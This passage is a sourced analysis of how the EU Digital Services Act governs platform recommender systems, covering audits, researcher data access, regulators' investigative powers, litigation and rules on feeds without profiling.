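Under Article 27, a platform must state in its terms and conditions the main parameters its recommender system uses and why some matter more than others. If it offers several ways to order the feed, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of data about a person to predict what they want. A true statement of parameters can still explain little, for instance if it lists likes, replies and viewing time without their ranking weights.

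Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) lists four kinds: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to health, minors and well-being. The platform has to consider how the design of its recommender system contributes to each. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which can include testing and changing the recommender.

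Suppose a video platform ranks by viewing time, and teenagers who linger on dieting videos get more and more of them. Article 27 requires the platform to disclose that viewing time matters. Article 34 requires it to examine whether this way of ranking harms minors' health, and Article 35 requires it to reduce any harm, perhaps by limiting how many dieting videos appear in a row. Under Article 37, the platform pays an auditor to judge whether it examined the risk diligently and whether the limit works. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the platform has to respond to any recommendations. Under Article 42, the platform publishes the assessment, the audit report and its response, without confidential passages. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, also reports each year on the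 most prominent risks and how platforms reduce them.

The public gets these reports late. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), Google's auditor examined the period from June 2024 to May 2025 and finished in August 2025. The reports came out in late November, when the oldest events they covered were almost 18 months old.

### What an auditor does

The accounting firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Auditors generally work under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past financial statements. It offers five main ways of gathering evidence. The examples in the last column are invented.

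| Technique | What the auditor does | Possible use on a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reads records, policies, settings or samples of code | Compares the ranking code with the published parameters |
| Observation | Watches staff carry out a procedure | Watches an engineer approve a ranking change |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the system | Interviews the head of the ranking team |
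| Confirmation | Gets evidence directly from a third party | Asks a fact-checker which ratings it sent the platform |
| Re-performance | Carries out a procedure independently | Switches off personalization and examines the feed |

These techniques come from financial auditing, where the systems being examined are fairly stable. Accounting software that blocks a payment for lacking a second signature will probably block the next one too, until someone changes the software. A safeguard in a feed can fail without anyone changing it. The limit on dieting videos might work when the auditor tests it in March but stop working by June if creators adopt slang that the platform's classifier doesn't recognize, even though the documents describing the limit are still correct. The ranking model also keeps training, and A/B tests give different users different versions, so one test account may not represent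 the rest.

Error thresholds can also be too lenient. For several duties, Google lists a threshold of 5%, which meant a safeguard could fail for up to 5% of the year, or about 18 days, before EY had to treat the failure as material. That may be reasonable for late confirmation emails, but it would be a poor standard for a limit meant to protect teenagers, since 5% of a large platform's teenage users could be hundreds of thousands of people. The threshold makes an exception for serious failures, so an auditor could still object to one that occurred less often.

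The ISAE 3000 standard allows auditors to do more than review documents. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit under this standard, notes that the choice of procedures depends on the auditor's judgment. The EU's detailed audit rules require auditors to test algorithmic systems when they have reasonable doubts about compliance.

### How auditors tested the same duties

To see how auditors used this freedom, Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round, published in late 2024: EY's audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's audit of TikTok. The reports run to about 180 pages and cover August 2023 to June 2024. Two of the researchers read each report in full. For three groups of duties on each platform, the team then recorded what the auditor tested, what evidence it cited, which limits it admitted and what it concluded.

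| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users had stated; Meta showed minors no ads | Left age checks unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
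| Target no ads using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could choose only permitted categories | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked ads with banned keywords |

EY concluded that YouTube's options influenced its recommendations, but didn't measure by how much. An option that changed one video in fifty would pass such a test, and so would YouTube's "not interested" button, which had only a small effect in Mozilla's experiment. Going by EY's description of its check on Facebook and Instagram, even an option that had no effect on the feed could have passed.

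KPMG asked the harder question of whether TikTok's options had kept working as the recommender changed, and reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes". Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted limits like this, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite similar difficulties. The difference shows only that TikTok's auditor demanded more evidence, not that TikTok's controls were worse.

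The researchers could read only the public versions, so EY may have recorded its accuracy figures in a confidential annex. They also left out the audits of X, Snapchat, Pinterest and LinkedIn. But DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports similar findings from its comparison of eight platforms on the duty to let users label commercial posts. Auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with unequal rigor, yet found all eight platforms compliant.

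*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes a larger gap in what the audits covered. EY inspected YouTube's recommender code and documentation, which no outside researcher could have done, and found that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. This was a useful check, but EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. An audit of this kind therefore can't establish whether ranking by those parameters is safe.

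### What auditors concluded in 2025 and 2026

Audit conclusions improved in the second round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 23 reports that platforms and search engines published in late 2025. Across all duties, negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. On the recommender duties in Articles 27 and 38, they fell from between 13% and 25% a year earlier to zero. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it audits TikTok, but the reports are public, so others can check its counts.

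| Duty, 2025 reports | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the main parameters (27.1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Let users change the options (27.3) | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling (38.1) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how design affects those risks (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
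| Reduce the risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

(The last row doesn't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight their parameters, and auditors mostly raised this in comments. An auditor can therefore find that a platform complies with Article 27 even though its users do not know whether a reply counts for more than a like. The results are weaker for Articles 34 and 35, which concern the recommender's effects on people.

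The overall opinions look much worse than the table. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion, compared with 16 of 19 the year before. Under the audit rules, a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Google objects to this rule, with some reason. EY found that Google's five services met 331 of 352 duties, yet all five received a negative overall opinion. One of YouTube's negative conclusions was for failing to publish 24 of its 33 sets of terms in every official EU language. That breach has nothing to do with which videos YouTube recommends. The number of negative overall opinions is therefore nearly useless as a measure of how well platforms control their feeds.

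Google reports that it had already fixed 18 of the 21 problems behind its negative audit conclusions. Many of the changes platforms made between the two rounds were to documents and procedures, such as clearer statements of parameters and formal frameworks for assessing risk. KPMG found that platforms still often failed to link their safeguards to anything measurable. Liberties and EPD, two European advocacy groups, were more critical of the second round of risk assessments, in which they found no baseline figures, no rates of amplification and no analysis of what users would have seen under a different design. Without these, an outsider can't judge whether a safeguard reduced a risk. Twitter's study of political amplification showed that platforms can produce such figures.

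*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the 2026 reports on 1 December, when they were still coming out, so a full count of negative audit opinions wasn't yet possible. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat, for example, added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, a user's stated age is no longer sufficient on its own under the guidelines, whereas EY had relied on stated ages in its first audit of Meta. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors a more definite standard to test against than the text of the law alone. The 2026 audits also cover a code of conduct on disinformation for the companies that have signed it.

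### Who chooses the auditor

Auditors have often reached no conclusion on the duties most relevant to recommenders. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to judge how those platforms had assessed and reduced systemic risks, because the Commission was already investigating. Their industry group had advised this, arguing that the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Albert adds that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

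Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is looking at it, and that EY itself reported Meta's full cooperation. This seems right, since an auditor can state what it found on the evidence it had, as auditors do in other fields. The omissions also matter in practice. According to the law firm Matheson, the Commission later took the preliminary view that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long people scrolled at night. In 2024, KPMG had a right to the data it needed to look into this.

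FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, showed that an audit could be done during an investigation. It concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it. FTI also criticized X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach. X had treated the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to consider that leaving the posts up might also create risks.

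X declined to follow these recommendations, citing the investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. For the second round, it replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO reached no conclusion on ten duties under investigation, including those to assess and reduce systemic risks. It reached no negative conclusion on the duties it did judge, and its overall opinion was negative only because of the ten omissions. The new audit doesn't help anyone decide whether FTI's criticisms were fair, because BDO didn't examine the same questions.

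Changing auditors is legal, and some EU laws on other kinds of audit require it so that auditors don't grow too close to their clients. But the platform picks and pays the replacement. Before the first audits, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems* of "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to make its practices look legitimate while avoiding responsibility for them. X's case fits the warning, though one case can't show how common the problem is, and some evidence points the other way. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors in 2025 and was still its auditor in 2026, when it gave the same rating. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

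Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. Rotation alone wouldn't have helped with X, which in effect escaped a critical audit by changing auditors. A regulator could instead assign the auditor and bill the platform, so that the auditor wouldn't depend on the platform for next year's contract.

### The difficulties auditors and platforms face

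Auditors have to apply a law that leaves many of its terms undefined. It gives no number for how "frequently" a user must post illegal content before a platform suspends them, and no measure of when a safeguard is "effective". The EU's audit rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no thresholds. They also require auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. Most of the detailed rules on systemic risks concern how the platform carried out its assessment, which encourages auditors to check the procedure instead of the result.

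Auditors have largely left interpretation of the law to their clients. EY agreed with Meta that it would give no opinions on what the law means, and BDO lists interpreting the duties among X's responsibilities. Facebook, for instance, treats users as frequent offenders after seven breaches in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours. Readers know this only from the audit report, so even a cautious audit can reveal something useful. But Holznagel argues that an auditor who adopts the platform's definitions ends up checking whether the platform complies with its own reading of the law. He would rather have auditors commit to an interpretation, even if they sometimes disagree with one another. FTI did this on a small scale when it used readability tests to decide whether X had written its terms in plain language.

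BDO notes, however, that different but acceptable ways of measuring compliance can give materially different results, and a platform could reasonably object if it failed a test that its competitor's auditor hadn't used. Solarova and colleagues accept that very rigid standards would also fail, because platforms differ and keep changing.

Platforms also complain that their risk assessments can be used against them. The law firm Slaughter and May describes Articles 34 and 35 as relying on "self-incrimination", since a company must explain how its product harms people and then wait for the Commission to decide whether it has done enough. *DSA tracker #10*, by datalawgy, records that in 2026 the Commission found AliExpress in breach of its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, based partly on the company's own risk assessments. However, the law punishes companies only for failing to assess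 or reduce risks, not for having them. A company that leaves a known risk out of its assessment also breaks the law, though it may hope that nobody notices. The auditor is supposed to make such omissions harder to hide, but can't do so if it checks only the risks that the company chose to include.

### Testing behavior and specific harms

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors add behavioral tests with simulated accounts to their usual methods. The tests could run for weeks, so auditors could detect a safeguard that stops working during that time. For instance, an auditor could switch off profiling on half the accounts and check whether those accounts still get recommendations based on what they watched. Auditors would still need documents and interviews to assess duties such as security and complaint handling, which simulated accounts cannot examine.

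They illustrate the idea with advertising to minors. One group of accounts has stated ages from 14 to 17 and the other from 18 to 25, and both groups have the same mix of interests, such as gaming and fitness. Each account uses the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors unless the minors' accounts receive significantly fewer ads matching their interests than the adults' accounts do.

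This rule needs more work, because small samples would lead auditors to report illegal profiling too easily. Suppose 30% of the adults' ads match their interests, compared with 22% of the minors'. With 100 ads per group, the difference isn't statistically significant, so the auditor would report illegal profiling. With 1,000 ads per group, the same difference is significant and the platform would pass. Comparing minors with one another would be better. If minors who watch gaming videos get more gaming ads than minors who watch fitness videos, their behavior is affecting the ads, but the auditor would still have to rule out that the platform is only matching each ad to the video beside it.

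Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that the tests take a lot of technical work and share the usual weaknesses of simulated accounts. They develop such tests themselves, so they have a stake in the proposal. But an auditor has a major advantage over academics who run simulated accounts, because it can ask the platform for logs and check whether real users get similar feeds.

Behavioral tests still need a question, and "harm to mental well-being" is too vague to test. The method that Meßmer and Degeling propose turns such a risk into specific scenarios in four steps:

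1. The auditor studies the platform and decides whom to involve, such as engineers, researchers and representatives of people who may be affected.
2. Together they write scenarios and choose the most important. Each one names who is affected, what the harm is, which part of the platform is involved and what could follow. In their example, a young adult in a personal crisis sees an excessive amount of self-harm content in a recommended timeline, which could worsen mental health crises among young adults.
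3. The auditor develops several ways to measure the scenario, such as examining code, tracking the spread of certain content or surveying users, and picks the best.
4. The auditor evaluates the results, recommends changes and reports in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

For the dieting videos, a scenario might be that girls aged 13 to 15 watch five such videos in a day, and a week later dieting makes up over a fifth of their feed. The auditor could check this in the platform's logs, check again after the platform introduces its limit, and run the same test on a competitor. Solarova and colleagues object that the method still relies on conventional techniques such as code review. That seems too harsh, since the method's third step also allows simulated accounts.

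Neither the law nor the method sets a threshold, so somebody still has to decide whether a fifth is too much. Scenarios also cover only harms someone has thought of, so they could easily have missed the way political parties changed their posts to suit Facebook's 2018 feed.

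## Legal powers to obtain data, documents and explanations

Audit reports give the auditor's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. Researchers and regulators in Europe have legal rights to some of that evidence. Courts can also compel companies to produce it, and employees sometimes leak it.

### Public data for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to a platform's data. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts and their like counts. According to the European Commission (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks. They don't have to work at a university, so non-profit groups can apply.

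Platforms often meet this duty through a research interface that returns the posts matching a query. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test of Meta's and TikTok's interfaces. Simulated accounts recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended to them around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, along with all the data sent to the user's device. The researchers then requested the same posts through the interfaces.

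| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Posts missing | 49.35%, because the account had too few followers | 17.7% to 23.3% within weeks, often because they broke TikTok's rules |
| Data fields available per post | 100 of 236 | 32 of 186 |

On TikTok, political posts disappeared at about twice the usual rate. Most of the missing fields record the platform's decisions, such as moderation labels and flags for posts it had demoted. A researcher can therefore see how many people liked a post but not whether the platform demoted it. Meta also allows only 1,000 queries a week, and downloading the comments on a few viral posts can use them all.

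Bekavac and Palmieri want "publicly accessible" to cover everything a platform recommends to its users, including the data sent with it. Someone with fifty followers might reasonably object to researchers storing even their public posts in bulk. Safeguards on how researchers store and use these posts seem a better answer than excluding them, since Instagram has already recommended them to strangers.

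### The fine on X

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing access to public data. The rest was for misleading users with its blue checkmarks and for an inadequate archive of advertisements. The Commission found that X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, and gave successful applicants too little data for too short a time. X's terms also banned researchers from scraping (collecting posts automatically from the site). X sold equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month, though it had argued that the data was confidential.

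The decision also clarified the law for other platforms. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, platforms can't use prices to restrict research, turn researchers away because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing the problems. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms on scraping, and it has six months to deliver them before an outside audit. The European Board for Digital Services had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission then clarified several points that X must follow. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining what is appropriate,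 and that it could still block scrapers by technical means.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission says it has a solid case. If X wins on the researcher-access part, other platforms could go back to interpreting their duties more narrowly.

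### Vetted access to non-public data

The second route, under Article 40(4), covers data that platforms don't publish, such as records of what they recommended to whom. The detailed rules, which the Commission adopted in July 2025, give A/B test results as one example. These could be the most valuable data available, because engineers themselves learn about their systems mostly from such tests.

An application goes through these steps:

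1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough.
2. The researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, either at home or in the country where the platform is established.
3. A home coordinator writes an initial assessment and forwards the application. The coordinator in the platform's country makes the decision, normally within 80 working days.
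4. If it approves, it formally requests the data from the platform. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.
5. The researcher studies the data under agreed security conditions and publishes the results free of charge.

Most of these decisions fall to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. In its survey of researchers, Coimisiún na Meán (2025) counted itself responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated as very large. Applicants must meet seven conditions, listed in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data secure and that they need it for the period requested. They must also study systemic risks in the EU or the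 measures against them, and commit to publishing their results.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe how their application failed five of the seven. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted to know how paid influencers and live streams had amplified candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface didn't deliver, and for non-public material such as reported posts and internal moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026.

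One problem was that Goanta and Iamnitchi submitted proof of their full-time university employment in a language the Irish regulator doesn't accept. The regulator also wanted more evidence of their independence and data security, a better justification for the data and periods requested, and a clearer account of what they would publish. They mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, though they also applied before the regulator had issued its guidance. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

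That may explain why so few people have applied. In the Irish regulator's survey, 103 researchers planned a total of 602 applications in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, coordinators across the EU had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, published around mid-2026, mentions one reported refusal. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a September lecture in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS reported that coordinators had not yet approved any applications.

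Applicants must also describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial. The law doesn't define "data", and according to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms prefer to read the word as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. On that reading, a researcher could get the average time teenagers spend on dieting videos but not the engineers' discussion of it. Article 40 also doesn't entitle researchers to have a platform run a new experiment.

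#### Privacy conditions

Applicants need a plan for managing the data, an assessment of the privacy risks, and security that meets international standards. These conditions are reasonable because a record of what someone watched can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation.

In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted guidelines on how the DSA fits with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026). They contain no chapter on Article 40 of the DSA, so they don't give applicants a standard way to satisfy a coordinator, but they do affect which records exist. While a user has switched to a feed that doesn't use profiling, the platform should stop collecting and processing data to profile them. A researcher comparing the two kinds of feed may therefore find fewer records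 for the one without profiling. A platform that identifies systemic risks will probably also have to write a privacy assessment, which regulators can request.

The EDPB doesn't rule out that recommending particular content to someone could count as an automated "decision" under the GDPR, especially if the consequences are serious. The person could then demand meaningful information about the logic involved. Few recommendations are likely to qualify, and a platform could explain the logic only as well as its engineers understand it.

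### What regulators can demand

Regulators can demand explanations from platforms without anyone's approval. Bekavac and Mayer point to Article 40(3) of the DSA, which lets regulators require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender system. In an investigation, the Commission can question staff, inspect offices, and order access to databases and algorithms. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its yearly turnover. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the limit is 6% for breaking the DSA's main duties. A company can avoid a decision against it by offering binding commitments to change.

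The Commission's specialists at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in 2023, help it interpret technical documents and test platforms' systems. Suppose they ask a platform's engineer to build a feed for a 14-year-old's account twice, with and without the past week's viewing history. If 8 of the first 50 videos are about dieting with the history and only 1 is without it, that week's viewing accounts for most of them. Researchers outside the company can't run this test on a real account. But the test covers only one account, and the specialists would still need logs to find out how many teenagers have similar feeds.

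A regulator can build a case without explaining any single recommendation. In November 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had failed to stop its feed from drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. TikTok had named some of these risks in its own assessments, but investigators found that it hadn't analyzed them properly or set suitable safeguards (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok can still contest the findings.

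#### The inquiry into X's recommender

Since December 2023, the Commission has been investigating how X manages the risks of its recommender system. On 26 January 2026 it extended that inquiry to X's announced switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. It also opened a case about Grok itself, after people used the chatbot to undress real people, including children, in photographs. The Commission can gather evidence by sending X further questions, interviewing people and carrying out inspections, and it can impose interim measures if X doesn't make meaningful changes, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).

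The inquiry into the recommender has to establish what "based on Grok" means. The phrase could refer to the code that Phoenix borrows from Grok or to Grok's labels on posts. X's engineers can fully explain this. They can also show whether anyone assessed the risks before the switch, because such an assessment would have left documents. They would find it much harder to explain why the new model favors one post over another.

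This route is slow. X had rewritten most of its ranking code by the time the Commission extended the inquiry, so some early evidence concerned a system that was no longer running. In December 2026, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* still described the Grok investigation as a test of whether the Commission can enforce the law.

#### Britain and China

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can require a company to let Ofcom staff watch remotely as an algorithm operates, and to run a test or demonstration for them. The DSA doesn't spell out this power. Ofcom can also have an outside expert write a report at the company's expense. A live test can reveal behaviour that the company's staff didn't know about or might have left out of a written explanation.

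British researchers have fewer rights to obtain data than the regulator. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Boutopoulou, who works for a publicly funded group that studies data access, argues that independent researchers need data to check whether platforms' new protections for children work.

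Since March 2022, China has required companies whose recommenders can influence public opinion to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. Companies must state the algorithm's type and use, and submit a self-assessment. The regulator published its first list, covering 30 algorithms including Douyin's, in August 2022. The public entries are short descriptions, about as informative as the lists of main parameters that European platforms put in their terms. Officials receive more information than the public does, but a description filed at launch can't show what the model has learned since. The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values", so the registry also helps the state control what people see.

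### Whistleblowers and courts

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal and the US securities regulator, and testified before the Senate that October. Most of what the public knows about the effects of Facebook's 2018 ranking change comes from these documents, which also contained research on how Instagram users compare themselves with others. *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) cites a leaked Instagram study of 100,000 users as an example of research that platforms rarely announce.

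A whistleblower can reveal things that outsiders didn't know to request, but only from files that the whistleblower could open and thought important. Facebook said the reporting misrepresented its research, and outsiders couldn't check whether this was true without the rest of the files. They also couldn't ask Facebook to repeat a study with a different group of users.

American courts can compel a fuller search. In a civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath. Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies for harming young people. According to a filing by school districts, unsealed in November 2025, Meta ran an experiment in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts allege that Meta then dropped the project and kept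 the result to itself. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. Whatever Meta's reason, regulators and researchers could hardly have requested a study they didn't know existed. But the experiment measured the effect of Facebook as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in two of the first trials, and the Los Angeles jury also found against YouTube. That summer, Meta agreed to a settlement worth billions of dollars, according to Boutopoulou. If the court approves it, American teenagers will get default time limits and restrictions on late-night use. By settling, a company also avoids further trials, where lawyers would have questioned more of its engineers in public, and documents the parties exchanged in confidence may stay sealed.

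#### The French criminal inquiry

X has been under criminal investigation in France since January 2025, when Paris prosecutors acted on complaints, including one from the member of parliament Éric Bothorel, that it had biased its algorithm. The prosecutors relied partly on a law against tampering with data-processing systems, which is usually used against hackers. In July 2025 X said it had refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm and data on users' posts. It denied manipulating the algorithm, called the investigation politically motivated, and objected that the experts it expected to examine the material were hostile to it. Prosecutors searched X's Paris office in February 2026, by which time the investigation also covered Grok.

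X's objection to the experts is serious because anyone who examines the full system will also see its spam defenses and trade secrets. But it doesn't justify withholding the material from everyone, since a court could appoint people acceptable to both sides.

Even if prosecutors obtained the algorithm, they would have to prove that someone deliberately changed it. A feed that favors one party wouldn't be enough proof, because Twitter's experiment found such a pattern without establishing whether the company's design had caused it. A message ordering an engineer to boost certain accounts would be much stronger evidence, as would the record of the change in the code. If X never recorded such an order, experts are unlikely to find evidence of it by studying the model's parameters.

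### Making platforms record and test more

Legal powers to obtain information help much more with secrecy than with engineers' own ignorance, because a platform can hand over only what it knows or has recorded. Under the DSA, a platform may answer a researcher's request by showing that it doesn't have the data. Twitter, for example, couldn't have told a regulator why right-wing parties gained more from its ranking, because it didn't know.

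Some of that ignorance comes from missing records, and the law can require companies to keep better records. Platforms must already keep the supporting documents for their risk assessments for three years. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve documents about changes to its recommender system until the end of that year. But such an order covers one company for a limited period, and the Commission issues it only after becoming suspicious.

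Stray and colleagues mention a broader proposal from advocacy groups that platforms publish a log of every major change. A useful entry would give the date, the old and new settings, the users affected, the reason, and the results of any A/B test. Platforms could delay publishing entries that would help spammers but give those entries to regulators at once.

A log of engineers' decisions would not record changes that come from the model's automatic training. To capture those, a platform could keep a full record of a small random sample of feeds, including the candidates, predictions, ranking weights, filters and model version. Suppose 400 million people each open their feed ten times a day, and the platform records one request in 100,000, or 40,000 a day. If each record contains 60 predictions for each of 3,000 candidates, at four bytes per prediction, the predictions would take up about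 29 gigabytes a day, which is very little for a large platform. If 1% of feeds contained a certain kind of video, a day's sample would be big enough to estimate that share to within about 0.1 percentage points.

The records would contain sensitive viewing histories, so they would need strict limits on access and a date for deletion. Even with the records, an investigator could not tell why the system made the predictions in them. Bekavac and Mayer cite earlier work on "decision provenance", which means tracing the inputs to a decision through every system that handled them. An investigator could use this to follow a bad recommendation back to a wrong spam label, for example.

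Stray and colleagues point out that questions about causes need experiments. The law could therefore also require platforms to run them on request. Suppose 20% of teenagers who watch a few dieting videos end up with a feed full of them, and a regulator wants to know whether a proposed limit would reduce that share to 19%. An experiment would need about 25,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment of that size is far beyond most outside researchers but routine for a large platform. The regulator could protect participants by requesting tests only of changes it expects to make the feed safer.

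Companies might object that regulators would end up designing their products, and the objection would be fair if a regulator could order any test. The duty could instead be limited to tests of a named systemic risk, with the question and the measure of success fixed in advance. This would at least stop companies from remaining ignorant of such a risk by choosing not to investigate it, as Anneke Buffone says Meta did.

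Such a duty could have helped explain Twitter's result. One proposed cause was that critics' replies pushed conservative politicians' tweets up the ranking. A regulator could have asked Twitter to give a random 1% of users a feed ranked without predicted replies, and to measure each party's reach again. If the right's advantage had shrunk, replies would have been part of the cause. Otherwise, Twitter could have tested the next explanation.

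## Rules on defaults, design and outcomes

Lawmakers can also regulate a feed without asking why it made any particular recommendation. They can require a platform to offer another kind of feed, to drop a feature, or to keep some kind of content below a set share. An inspector can check compliance using simulated accounts or logs, without interpreting the model's parameters. Choosing the rule is the hard part, because a platform can obey a badly chosen one without improving anyone's feed.

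### Feeds without profiling

The duty to offer a feed without profiling, set out in Article 38 of the DSA (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*), applies to each of a platform's recommender systems. In a complaint against Meta, the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) explains that a person's online behavior does not determine what they see in such a feed or the order in which they see it.

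The article doesn't specify what should replace profiling. A platform could offer a chronological feed, or show everyone in a country the same popular videos. The popular videos could express just as much anger as those in a profiled feed, because they would still be the ones that drew the most responses. But a teenager who lingered on a dieting video wouldn't get more of them as a result.

Article 38 doesn't require platforms to report how many people use the option, and good figures are scarce. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of those who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand. But they were paid volunteers in a country where Article 38 doesn't apply, and X puts that feed one tap away on the home screen. Far fewer people probably use the option where it is harder to find.

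Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over how it offered users a feed not based on profiling. According to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the group argued that the option on Facebook and Instagram was hard to reach and that people who chose it lost essential functions. The apps also returned users to the profiled feed at the start of every session and when they moved between sections. The court found Meta's Irish subsidiary in breach of Article 38 and of the duty to make the choice easy. Yet the 2025 audits contained no negative conclusions on Article 38, which suggests that an option can satisfy an auditor even if the app keeps undoing the user's choice. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, has filed a similar complaint about YouTube, whose option it calls counter-intuitive and difficult to access.

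Even an easy way to switch off profiling does little if few people use it. Suppose dieting videos make up 20% of a group of teenagers' feeds with profiling and 5% without it. If 2% of the teenagers switch profiling off, the group's average falls only to 19.7%. If profiling is off from the start and 20% switch it on, the average is 8%. People vs Big Tech, a campaign coalition, therefore wants the largest platforms to leave profiling off by default. The weakness is that the teenagers who switch profiling on may be the ones most drawn to such videos.

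### American laws on minors' feeds

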